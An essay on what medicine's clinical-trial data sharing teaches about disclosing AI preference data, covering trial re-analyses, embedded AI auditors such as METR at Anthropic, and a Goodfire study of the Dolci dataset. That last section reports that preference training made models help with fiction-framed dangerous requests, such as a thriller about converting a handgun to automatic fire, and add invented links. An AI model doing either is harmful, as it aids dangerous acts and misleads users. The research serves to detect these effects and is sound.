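Jeffrey Drazen, a medical journal editor, helped write the Institute of Medicine's 2015 report. Vivli's *Shaping the next 10 years in Data Sharing* records that at a conference eight years later, he wanted to know what share of requests companies deny because they fear misuse, and suspected that it was low. If someone so familiar with the subject had to ask, the platforms were probably not reporting their refusals clearly enough. A platform for preference data could publish every refusal with the reason and who made the decision,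 which would make it harder for a developer to admit only friendly researchers.

### How much researchers use the data

Researchers did not request most of the trials available in the platforms' early years. Ann Marie Navar of Duke University and colleagues counted requests to CSDR, YODA and a smaller platform. Healio's *Open access platforms underutilized* (2016) reports that they found requests for 505 of 3,255 trials, or 15.5%. Some sources, including *Data sharing and reuse in clinical research* (Waithira, Mukaka and colleagues, 2024), give the figure as 15.7%.

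Few requests had led to a publication. The table shows the percentages that Waithira and colleagues quote from earlier research, next to a separate count based on the platforms' websites.

| Platform | Requests leading to a publication, as quoted | Approved requests in the separate count | Of these, requests with a journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDR | 18.6% | 313 | 61 (19.5%) |
| YODA | 16.8% | 159 | 27 (17.0%) |
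| Vivli | 6.5% | 84 | 4 (4.8%) |

The two sets of figures are close, so the quoted percentages are probably also shares of approved requests. They would be even lower as shares of all requests submitted.

BioLINCC, an older public repository that holds data from studies funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, did better. According to *Data sharing in clinical trials*, 30% of the 370 requests it received from 2000 to 2016 led to at least one publication, though its users had had much longer to finish their work.

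Systems that do not require a research plan have different users. Drug companies made more than twice as many document requests to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2025 as universities and research institutes did. EMA's figures show that drug companies and consultants also received 56% of the pages it released that year, while academics received 10%. Requesters do not have to give a reason, and some of the companies may have been checking a rival's safety evidence, which also serves patients. But an AI developer worried about competitors would have good reason to prefer a system like YODA's, which excludes commercial use.

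### What low use does and does not show

The 15.5% figure dates from when the platforms were only a few years old. Ohmann and colleagues report that use has grown steadily since then. By early 2019, though, researchers had requested fewer than half of the studies ever listed on CSDR. Publications also take years to appear, which may explain much of Vivli's low rate.

Low use can mean that people do not want the data or that they cannot get them. Waithira and colleagues surveyed 643 researchers and data specialists, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Among the 295 who had never used other people's data, 53% said they had not needed to, 22% could not find what they wanted, and 12.5% had found it but could not get access. Among those who had used shared data, about three quarters had run into unclear procedures or excessive bureaucracy. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages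 may not hold for other researchers, but both lack of demand and difficulty getting data clearly contribute to low use.

Counting publications also misses some uses. The most common purpose in the survey was to help design a new study, which may never produce a paper about the old data. Sharing may also improve research even if nobody requests the data. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told the Vivli conference that the quality of trial data had risen as more researchers gained access. He did not present a study to support this, but it is plausible that people keep better records when they know outsiders may examine them, and annotation vendors might do the same.

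Low use would be a stronger objection if preparing the data were expensive. Preparing the data from two British trials took 40 to 50 hours of staff time per trial, at a cost of roughly £2,500 to £3,200 each, according to Ohmann and colleagues. On CSDR, companies do much of this work only after the panel has approved a request, so they spend little on trials that nobody requests.

A few datasets can account for much of the benefit of sharing. Rowhani-Farid, Grewal and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical trial data sharing*, studied 77 projects from the institute behind BioLINCC. Outside researchers had published 53 papers using data from these projects, 23 of them based on one heart failure trial, TOPCAT. The trial's main result had been negative, and 15 of the 23 papers re-examined the main outcome. If preference data followed this pattern, most datasets would go unused, while one from a widely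 used or controversial model would attract dozens of researchers.

Rowhani-Farid and colleagues also compared these projects with 77 similar ones from the US National Cancer Institute, which then let each research group decide who could see its data. They found that 26% of the heart institute's projects had shared data, compared with 5% of the cancer institute's. Data from the cancer institute's projects had led to only two papers by outside researchers. But only 11 of the heart institute's 77 projects offered data through its central repository, and the two institutes differ in other ways, so the repository may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison suggests that AI developers might share less if each handled its own requests than if they used a common platform.

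The figures are more worrying for anyone who wants disclosure to hold developers to account. Of the 586 approved requests counted from the platforms' websites, only four proposed to re-analyse or confirm an earlier finding. Researchers mostly want to answer new questions, which probably do more for their careers. Trial investigators are also less willing to share data for a re-analysis. In one survey that Ohmann and colleagues cite, 73% would do so, compared with 97% for a study combining several trials. A platform for preference data might therefore produce plenty of research on human opinion but very few checks of whether a developer had followed its specification. If lawmakers want those checks, they will probably have to pay somebody to do them.

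### The morning sickness trial

Researchers who check a trial may be unable to show others the evidence. Navindra Persaud, a Canadian doctor, and his colleagues faced this problem with doxylamine-pyridoxine, a common treatment for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. The FDA had approved it based on one trial, which also supported a guideline recommending it as the first drug to try. Earlier reports of the trial had all concluded that the drug worked.

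In *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial*, Persaud, Meaney and colleagues (2018) describe trying to obtain the clinical study report and the participants' records. The manufacturer, Duchesnay, did not reply, and the European Medicines Agency did not have the documents. The FDA warned that an answer might take several years. Health Canada agreed to provide the report if the researchers signed a confidentiality agreement.

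The report was a PDF of more than 6,600 pages, so statistical software could not read its data tables directly. The team extracted the numbers twice, once by hand and once with software, and compared the results to catch mistakes.

The trial had assigned 140 women to the drug and 140 to a placebo for two weeks. It measured their symptoms on a scale from 3 (none) to 15. In the placebo group, 65% of the women completed the trial, compared with 80% of those on the drug, so the result depended on how the analysts dealt with missing scores.

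The original plan was to replace each woman's missing scores with her last recorded one. If she left on day 5, her score from that day would also be used for day 15. With this method, symptoms fell by a statistically significant 0.73 points more on the drug than on the placebo (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.25). The plan also included a check using only women with complete data, which gave a difference of 0.38 points (−0.08 to 0.84), compatible with no effect. The 2010 journal article on the trial reported the first result and left out the second.

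Either method could bias the result. Symptoms were easing in both groups, so carrying forward an early score probably made women who left look sicker than they would have been by day 15, which would have favoured the drug. Excluding the women who left could hide a real benefit if they had left because the placebo was not helping. Persaud and colleagues tried seven analyses. The drug did better than the placebo in every one, by 0.31 to 0.73 points, but the difference was statistically significant in only two.

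The size of the effect is the bigger problem. The trial's planners seem to have treated a difference of 3 points as clinically important when they decided how many women to recruit. Even the most favourable estimate is a quarter of that. The planners may only have hoped for 3 points, and some women might welcome a smaller improvement, but a doctor who had read only the earlier articles would not have known how far the result fell short.

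The confidentiality agreement allowed the team to publish these conclusions but not to share the report or the participants' data. Health Canada also refused requests, made under two laws, to let them post the data publicly. A reader who wanted to check the extraction for errors or try an eighth analysis would have had to apply to Health Canada and perhaps sign a similar agreement. In the same year, Peter Doshi, who had refused to sign such an agreement for other medicines, won his court case.

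A contract for preference data could avoid some of this. It could forbid researchers to copy records but allow them to publish any summary figure and their full code. It could also guarantee the same access to anyone who wants to check a published result.

### Auditors inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, employee-like access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of this information could help malicious actors, and some, including information about training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the unpublished information and publish their conclusions.

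METR previously had to rely more on what Anthropic chose to provide. For a 2025 review, METR used internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers, and interviews with key employees. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR asked more than two dozen questions and saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of Anthropic's report. With access like an employee's, METR can look for things it did not know to ask about.

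Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

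Readers of Persaud's re-analysis can at least see seven estimates and decide which they believe, but METR's readers have to trust its judgment on evidence that it says experts could interpret differently. Anthropic also had more control than a drug company has in Europe. It could redact any non-public information, whereas the European Medicines Agency can reject a company's claims of commercial secrecy.

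Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

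The first objection is hard to answer because Anthropic compares the arrangement to supervisors working inside banks, and a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The second is also serious, although METR told readers how much Anthropic had redacted, which suggests that METR is willing to embarrass the company. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

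OpenAI followed in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations that test or study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Other developers will need auditors as well. In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

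| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | Does access cover preference data? | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Depends on the scope agreed with each | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | Unclear | Unclear |

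The "probably" for METR rests on a promise, quoted by Gyges, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that embedded evaluators would help assess "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". Preference data are part of that process. But METR specialises in severe risks, and its first assessment under the new arrangement was about the pace of research. Even with access to the data, six people with that task are unlikely to check whether annotators favoured flattering answers or one side of a political argument.

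If a developer or a law gave auditors the task, they could do some things that outside researchers cannot. An auditor inside OpenAI could have learned of the new use of clicks before the GPT-4o update went out, whereas a researcher applying through a platform might have received the data months after the company withdrew the update. Auditors could also compare the final dataset with the judgments a developer had deleted, and report how many annotators it had dismissed for disagreeing with its guidelines.

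Many researchers can use a platform and check one another's work, whereas a single team chosen by the developer can make a mistake that nobody else can find. EconoTimes reports that the AI company Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, and that its head of policy, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. To make an audit repeatable, a developer could keep the exact records the auditor used and let a second team, chosen by someone else, run the same analysis.

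## What independent researchers found in released trial data

Releasing trial data could improve medicine in three ways. Outsiders might find errors in published work, researchers who expect outsiders to check their data might make fewer errors, and the data might help answer new questions. Outsiders have found serious errors, and shared data have led to dozens of new studies, but it is much harder to tell whether disclosure prevents errors.

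### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, partly because they hoped it would keep people with flu out of hospital. Much of the evidence for this came from a 2003 analysis funded by Roche, in which Laurent Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials and reported that the drug more than halved hospital admissions and infections of the lower airways. Most of the trials had never appeared in full in a journal, so few people outside the company could check the claim.

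According to *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors for the Prevention and Treatment*, the flaws in Kaiser's analysis led a team at Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, to rely only on clinical study reports. Team members Doshi and Jefferson obtained some of these reports through a 2011 request to the European Medicines Agency.

The team's full review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from about 7 days to 6.3, but did not reduce hospital admissions. Fewer people on the drug reported pneumonia, but the trials had no agreed definition of pneumonia, and the difference was not statistically significant in the trials that recorded it on a more detailed form. The drug also caused nausea and vomiting.

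Once both sides had the data, they disagreed about how to interpret them. Another team, funded by an unrestricted grant from Roche, analyzed patients with laboratory-confirmed flu separately. Among these patients, those given oseltamivir recovered about a day sooner and fewer were hospitalized. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* notes that patients with similar symptoms but no confirmed flu did not benefit. Cochrane's average included everyone in the trials, so it is the better guide for a doctor who has no quick flu test and has to treat both groups. A doctor who can test patients first has more reason to use the result for confirmed flu.

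Even with full disclosure, the trials could not give reliable results on serious complications, because they were too small and had mostly enrolled healthy adults. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, published in 2023, combined the study reports with newer trials and still found no clear reduction in hospital admissions. Few patients were admitted, so the analysis may have missed a small benefit. If so, doctors would have to treat a very large number of people to prevent one admission.

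Official advice changed slowly. Two years after the Cochrane review, Penttinen and Catchpole (2016) reported in *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors* that European countries still generally followed guidance from the 2009 pandemic. In 2017 the World Health Organization took oseltamivir off its core list of essential medicines and recommended it only for severely ill patients in hospital.

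### Paroxetine and Study 329

In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues published the results of Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, sponsored the trial. The article called the drug "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015). Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues re-analysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015) and concluded that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for these patients.

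The trial had assigned 275 adolescents to paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. After eight weeks, scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo. The 1.6-point gap between paroxetine and the placebo was not statistically significant, and the trial's planners had decided in advance that only a gap of at least 4 points would matter to patients.

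Paroxetine had done significantly better on only four outcomes, none of which was in the protocol. The company's report said these outcomes came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned who had received which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this but did not get it.

The independent researchers' results on effectiveness matched those in the company's clinical study report. The company had calculated correctly, but the published article gave readers the wrong impression. Anyone with the protocol and the report could have discovered this without seeing individual participant data.

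Checking the harms took more work. The company's coding system could record suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability". An appendix to the study report contained the trial doctors' original words, so Le Noury and colleagues recoded them without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also asked for the case report forms, on which the doctors had recorded each patient's visits.

GSK supplied about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop so awkward that in effect one person had to do the reading. That person checked the forms of 93 patients, most of whom had left the trial early. The forms contained 23 harms among patients on paroxetine, 17 among those on imipramine and 10 among those on placebo that nobody had copied into the appendix.

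| Document | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Journal article | The authors considered paroxetine safe and effective |
| Protocol | The four favourable outcomes were not among those planned |
| Clinical study report | Paroxetine did no better than the placebo on the planned outcomes; doctors had described suicidal behaviour |
| Case report forms | The report's list of harms was incomplete |

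The re-analysis also has weaknesses. Some of the researchers joined because they already doubted the article, and the team read the forms of patients especially likely to have been harmed. The team coded the harms blind and released its data partly to answer such concerns. GSK maintained that the original article reflected its authors' honestly held views.

The re-analysis probably had little effect on prescribing. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* pointed out that the FDA had first warned about the drug's risks in young people more than ten years earlier. GSK had also already agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article about it.

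The journal was much slower. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal first attached a warning to the article in September 2025, ten years after the re-analysis and three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, and Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that the lawyer was still waiting for the results of the journal's review. Someone who found a serious fault in a developer's preference data might wait just as long for a correction, unless a law required the developer to respond.

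### Rosiglitazone

The paroxetine affair also helped expose a possible problem with rosiglitazone (Avandia), GSK's diabetes drug. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its trials of paroxetine in children, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. To settle the case, GSK agreed to post trial results on a public register, which the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski later used to study rosiglitazone.

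In 2007, independent researchers pooled 42 trials, many of them unpublished. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone than on the alternatives, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. *Thiazolidinediones*, a history of this class of drugs, records that FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased heart risk. The FDA added a prominent warning to the packaging that year. In 2010, Europe took the drug off the market and the United States severely restricted it.

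The evidence linking rosiglitazone to heart attacks later looked weaker. The 42 trials had not been designed to measure heart attacks, and *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that the increase was no longer statistically significant when other researchers used different methods, which may have suited the data better. GSK's own large trial, RECORD, followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. It found no overall increase in deaths or hospital admissions from heart disease and stroke, but had too few heart attacks to show whether the drug made them more likely. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that researchers at Duke University re-examined the RECORD data at the FDA's request and confirmed the findings. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

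Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, re-examined the drug's risks using individual participant data from 33 GSK trials, which they obtained through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. Rosiglitazone clearly increased the risk of heart failure. The odds of a heart attack were 17% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 8% lower to 51% higher. When the researchers added published summaries of other trials, the estimated increase fell to 9%. The participants' records also contained more heart attacks than the summaries GSK had released earlier.

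Public summaries therefore made an early warning possible, but fuller data later suggested that it had probably overstated the risk of heart attack. Regulators may still have been right to act in 2007, since other diabetes drugs were available. But some patients may have stopped taking a drug that suited them because of the higher early estimate. Early findings from preference data could also be exaggerated, especially if researchers have only a summary or a small sample.

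### How often re-analyses disagree

All these drugs were controversial before outsiders obtained the full data, so we can't infer much from them about how common such errors are. Researchers need to check a random sample of trials to find out.

In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022), Siebert, Gaba and colleagues listed the 292 main trials behind medicines that the EU approved from 2017 to 2019, picked 62 at random and asked the sponsors for individual participant data. Six sponsors supplied data for 10 of the trials, after a median wait of 253 days.

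One researcher then analysed the main outcomes using the protocol and the data, without seeing the published results, and colleagues compared his conclusions with the company's. They matched at once in five of the trials. In the other five, they matched after he consulted the company's analysis plan and corrected differences in method. In all ten trials, the main outcome was still the one in the original protocol. The researchers did find that one article, on the antidepressant esketamine, presented results misleadingly. The trial's rules did not allow a test of the lower dose if the higher dose failed, but the article reported an encouraging result for the lower dose anyway.

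Ten successes out of ten sounds reassuring, but it is a small number. If 26% of all such trials had wrong conclusions, a random sample of ten would still contain no errors about one time in 20:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The ten trials were also not a random sample, because each sponsor chose whether to share its data. A company that knows its analysis is sound has less to fear from a check. The 52 trials whose data were withheld may be just as reliable, and many sponsors gave ordinary reasons for refusing. In 13 cases a follow-up study was still running, and in nine the sponsor cited confidentiality. But 40 of the 52 trials belonged to companies with a public policy of sharing data. For the full set of 62 trials, the study establishes only that outsiders could confirm 16%.

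Anonymisation limited even the successful checks. One sponsor had deleted patients' body weights, so the researchers could not test a claim about weight loss. In another trial, they counted one patient twice because removing identifying details had hidden that the patient had entered screening twice.

Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022) had similar results with surgical trials in *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*. They asked for data from 130 trials, received them for four, and reproduced the main result of all four. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which five teams of doctoral students independently re-analysed a German trial of treatment for rectal cancer. Most of the teams confirmed the trial's main finding. The original investigators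 helped with the exercise.

Burgwinkel and colleagues also cite a survey of published re-analyses, 35% of which reached a different conclusion from the original. The gap between 35% and none of 14 probably comes from selection in both directions. People are more likely to re-analyse a trial they distrust, and journal editors are more interested in re-analyses that overturn a result, while sponsors are more likely to share data that support the original conclusion. The true rate of error is probably between zero and 35%, but these studies cannot narrow it much further.

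Some errors are honest mistakes. In 2018 a team reported that a programme teaching people with chronic lung disease to manage their own condition had helped them. Ten months later the journal retracted the article because the team, while using the data for a second study, had found a coding error that swapped the two groups and made a harm look like a benefit. Outsiders with the data and the code might have found the error sooner, but only if somebody had looked. Researchers who reviewed 172 requests to the US heart institute's data repository found that just two were made to reproduce a result.

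Regulators can check trial data more easily than independent researchers because they can demand it. The FDA routinely re-analyses the trials that companies submit, while the European Medicines Agency does not. The Jerusalem Post's *FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction* reports a recent case involving Amgen's drug Tavneos. A public body with access to preference data could also check it routinely, including data from developers that would never volunteer it.

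### What journal articles leave out

Researchers can learn more about omissions by comparing different accounts of the same trial. This avoids part of the selection problem, because a regulator publishes the study reports of every company that applies, not just those willing to share them.

*Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* (Paludan-Müller, Créquit and Boutron, 2021) examined 42 trials of 13 cancer drugs from the European Medicines Agency's website. The table shows how often each source gave basic figures on harm, counting only the trials for which that source had results.

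| Figure | Study reports (37 trials) | ClinicalTrials.gov (36 trials) | Journal articles (32 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one serious adverse event | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Deaths due to adverse events | 92% | 0% | 38% |
| Patients who dropped out because of adverse events | 86% | 78% | 78% |

Two sources often gave different figures for the same result. In 18 of 20 trials, the study report and the article differed on how many patients dropped out because of side effects. Some of these differences may be innocent, because cancer trials can continue for years and the documents may cover different periods. But a reader who has only the article cannot tell whether a difference is innocent or misleading. The study reports also appeared later, a median of 4.3 years after a trial had collected the data on its main outcome, compared with 2.2 years for the articles.

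Missing details do not always change the overall result. Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson (2020), in *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, compared documents from 24 studies of vaccines against the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The study reports filled 58,412 pages and the journal articles 463. The articles contained 44% of the data on benefits that the researchers chose to compare, and 31% of the data on harms. Yet none of the combined estimates differed significantly between the reports and the articles. For serious harms, for example, both gave a risk ratio of 1.01, meaning that such harms were about equally common in the vaccine and comparison groups.

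Public registers also seem to add information without changing many conclusions. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* (Alqaidoom, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) examined 101 reviews done without a register search. Searching registers found further trials for 63 of them, but only 20 had trials with results that the researchers could add. On average, the combined estimates did not change. For outcomes such as death or recovery, the average ratio of new to old estimates was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.01.

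This is good evidence that the added trials made little difference on average, but not that hidden results are harmless. For the other 43 reviews, the register listed relevant trials without usable results, and those trials may include the most disappointing ones. A small average change can also conceal a few large ones. Someone deciding whether to take a particular drug needs to know whether any of its harms went unreported, even if most other drugs have no unreported harms.

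The findings on vaccines and registers weaken the case for publishing everything about every trial in the hope of frequent surprises, but they support making the full record available when a result is important or in doubt. The same approach could limit the burden of disclosing preference data. Most datasets may not change anyone's view of a model, but researchers cannot know in advance which ones will.

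### Whether disclosure changes conduct

People may report their results more honestly if they know that others can compare their article with a public plan. Alqaidoom and colleagues describe this as an assumption behind compulsory registration. If it is correct, a count of re-analyses leaves out much of the benefit of disclosure.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published later. The later teams had registered their trials in advance and had to name the main outcome. The earlier teams had not, so they had more freedom to pick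 a favourable result afterwards.

In support of this explanation, about half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. Without registration, some of the researchers might have presented that outcome as the main one, and the success rate would have looked much closer to the earlier one.

But the comparison cannot prove that registration caused the change, because the registered trials were all more recent than the unregistered ones. By 2000 many patients in both groups of a trial were taking effective drugs such as statins, so a new treatment had less room to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Statistical adjustment cannot fully separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes over the same period. A better test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years,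 or require registration from some randomly chosen sponsors before others.

The antidepressant fluoxetine worked better than a placebo in early trials on young people, but the benefit has since shrunk to almost nothing. In *Necessary but still unacknowledged lessons from pediatric fluoxetine trials*, Plöderl considers trial registration as one explanation, along with changes in who paid for the trials and in what patients expected from treatment.

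Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, led a team that tested more directly whether companies reported their trials honestly. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. In 2022 the team repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, and again companies had published nearly all the positive ones. The table shows what happened to the trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable.

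| What happened to the trial | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Published as negative | 3 | 7 |
| Published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not published | 22 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 15 |

The share of unfavourable trials that companies reported honestly rose from 8% to 47%. The 47% comes from only 15 newer trials, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also better evidence than Kaplan and Irvin's. Turner's team compared each article with an independent verdict on the same trial, and a more effective standard treatment or a less promising drug cannot explain why a company would publish a negative trial as negative.

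The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Medical journals began requiring trial registration in 2005, and Congress passed the law on reporting results in 2007. But companies had also faced lawsuits over paroxetine, and Turner's first study had embarrassed the makers of antidepressants. Any of these could have made companies more careful. The four newer drugs also came from only a few companies, whose reporting may have been better from the start.

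Misreporting has not stopped. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, published in November 2026, the psychiatrist Kennedy argued that a leading psychiatry journal had presented a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity as clearly positive, although the FDA had judged it negative. Kennedy spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings. If few people are prepared to do that much work, a company may reasonably expect its misreporting to go unnoticed even after the documents become public.

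Weak rules seem to do little to increase data sharing. From July 2018, a group of leading medical journals required articles on clinical trials to state whether the authors would share their data. Bergeat and colleagues compared 65 surgical trials published before the rule with 65 published after it. The number with a statement rose from none to 11, and five of those promised to share data on request. None of the five teams replied to the researchers. Bergeat and colleagues obtained data from two of the 65 trials in each period. Many of the journals had not fully adopted the rule, so the study tested a weakly enforced duty to make a statement, not a duty to share. A law that only required AI developers to say whether they would share preference data could also lead to more statements without more sharing.

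Selection also makes it hard to tell from the trials researchers can examine whether disclosure rules deter misreporting. The six sponsors who gave data to Siebert and colleagues had not switched the main outcome in any of the ten trials. The rules may have discouraged them from switching, or honest sponsors may have been more willing to share their data. Turner's studies are less open to this problem because the FDA already had the trials, so companies could not choose which ones the researchers saw.

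Deterrence in medicine relies on a dated plan that outsiders can compare with what happened later. If an AI developer could revise its annotator guidelines after seeing the judgments and publish only the final version, little would deter it from adjusting the rules to fit the data. If it had to register each version before using it, it would run a greater risk of being caught.

### New studies from old data

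Researchers have mostly requested shared data to study new questions, and most of the papers they have published from it do the same. *Social media attention and citations of published outputs from re-use* classifies the 89 papers published from data on the main platforms by the end of 2019. Of these, 48 analysed new questions, 34 combined several trials, four concerned research methods and three were re-analyses. One re-analysis was of Study 329, another suggested that the original article on a trial of a lung disease treatment had overstated the benefit, and the third confirmed the result of a heart trial.

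There is therefore direct evidence that sharing leads to new research, since most of these papers could not have been written without the data. Their effect on practice is less clear. Official bodies had cited only six of the 89. One of those citations was in a British review that listed the paper as irrelevant, and two others were in World Health Organization documents on vaccination. Other researchers had cited the papers about as often as ordinary articles from the same journals, a median of three times compared with four. All of the papers had appeared since 2015 and the count ended in April 2020, so many had had little time to gain influence.

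Selection can affect new research as well as re-analysis. A team that combines only the trials available on a platform may get a different answer from one that includes every trial. Wallach and colleagues' estimate for heart attacks changed when they added outside results, and they could see the difference because summaries of the other trials were public. If only the most open AI developers shared preference data, researchers could learn a lot about how people judge AI responses, but they would not know whether the same patterns held at companies that refused.

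## What independent researchers found in published preference data

Independent researchers have found that training on published preference data can change a model in ways its developers probably did not intend. They have looked most closely at Dolci, a dataset used to train Olmo 3, and found that training on it made several models more likely to help with dangerous requests. They have had mixed success in correcting such effects. They could not trace some tendencies, including a political lean, to particular examples.

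### How Goodfire examined Dolci

Goodfire develops tools for examining what happens inside AI models. Before training a model on Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire tried to predict what the model would learn from them.

The researchers first needed a list of concepts to look for. A language model produces many internal numbers as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these numbers down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. An active feature often corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as a refusal, an emoji or a passage of scripture. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers, applied the autoencoder to it, and grouped features that tended to be active together, treating each group as one concept.

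Next, they sorted the preference pairs by topic, ignoring which response had won. In simplified form, a pair scored 1 for a concept that appeared only in the chosen response, −1 for one that appeared only in the rejected response, and 0 otherwise. Chosen responses may contain more of almost everything because they are longer, so the researchers subtracted the average for the rest of the dataset:

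predicted change = average score on this topic − average score elsewhere

Suppose 1,000 pairs involve requests for illegal goods. A refusal appears only in the chosen response in 100 of them and only in the rejected response in 300, so the average is (100 − 300) / 1,000, or −0.20. If the average for the other pairs is 0.05, the predicted change is −0.25, and training should make the model less likely to refuse such requests. The researchers kept a prediction only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data.

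They then trained the model on the pairs with DPO and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (R² = 0.9). Another version of the method, which predicted how answers to one narrow type of prompt at a time would change, explained 58%. Many of these types made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, so they had less influence on training. Both results come from prompts in Dolci, and the predictions might be less accurate for questions unlike those in the dataset.

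Because each prediction came from a known group of pairs, the researchers could read the pairs in that group. An AI model drafted a description of each group, and the researchers checked it against examples.

### What models learned from Dolci

The most serious finding was that the model refused fewer harmful requests after preference training. Many of the pairs behind this change present a dangerous request as fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), a post for a wider audience, quotes one that asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find someone selling an unnamed substance. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. The trained model also played along when a user asked it to imagine it was writing a thriller and describe a character who had illegally converted a handgun to fully automatic fire.

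After preference training, all four models that the researchers tested refused fewer harmful requests. The models ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the largest was trained on a different open dataset, Tulu 3. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was an improvement.

The model also began adding many more links to its answers, especially when people asked for help with sensitive subjects. The researchers checked the links and found that almost all were invented. The model had learned to include links because answers with them tend to be preferred, but it had not learned to make sure the links worked.

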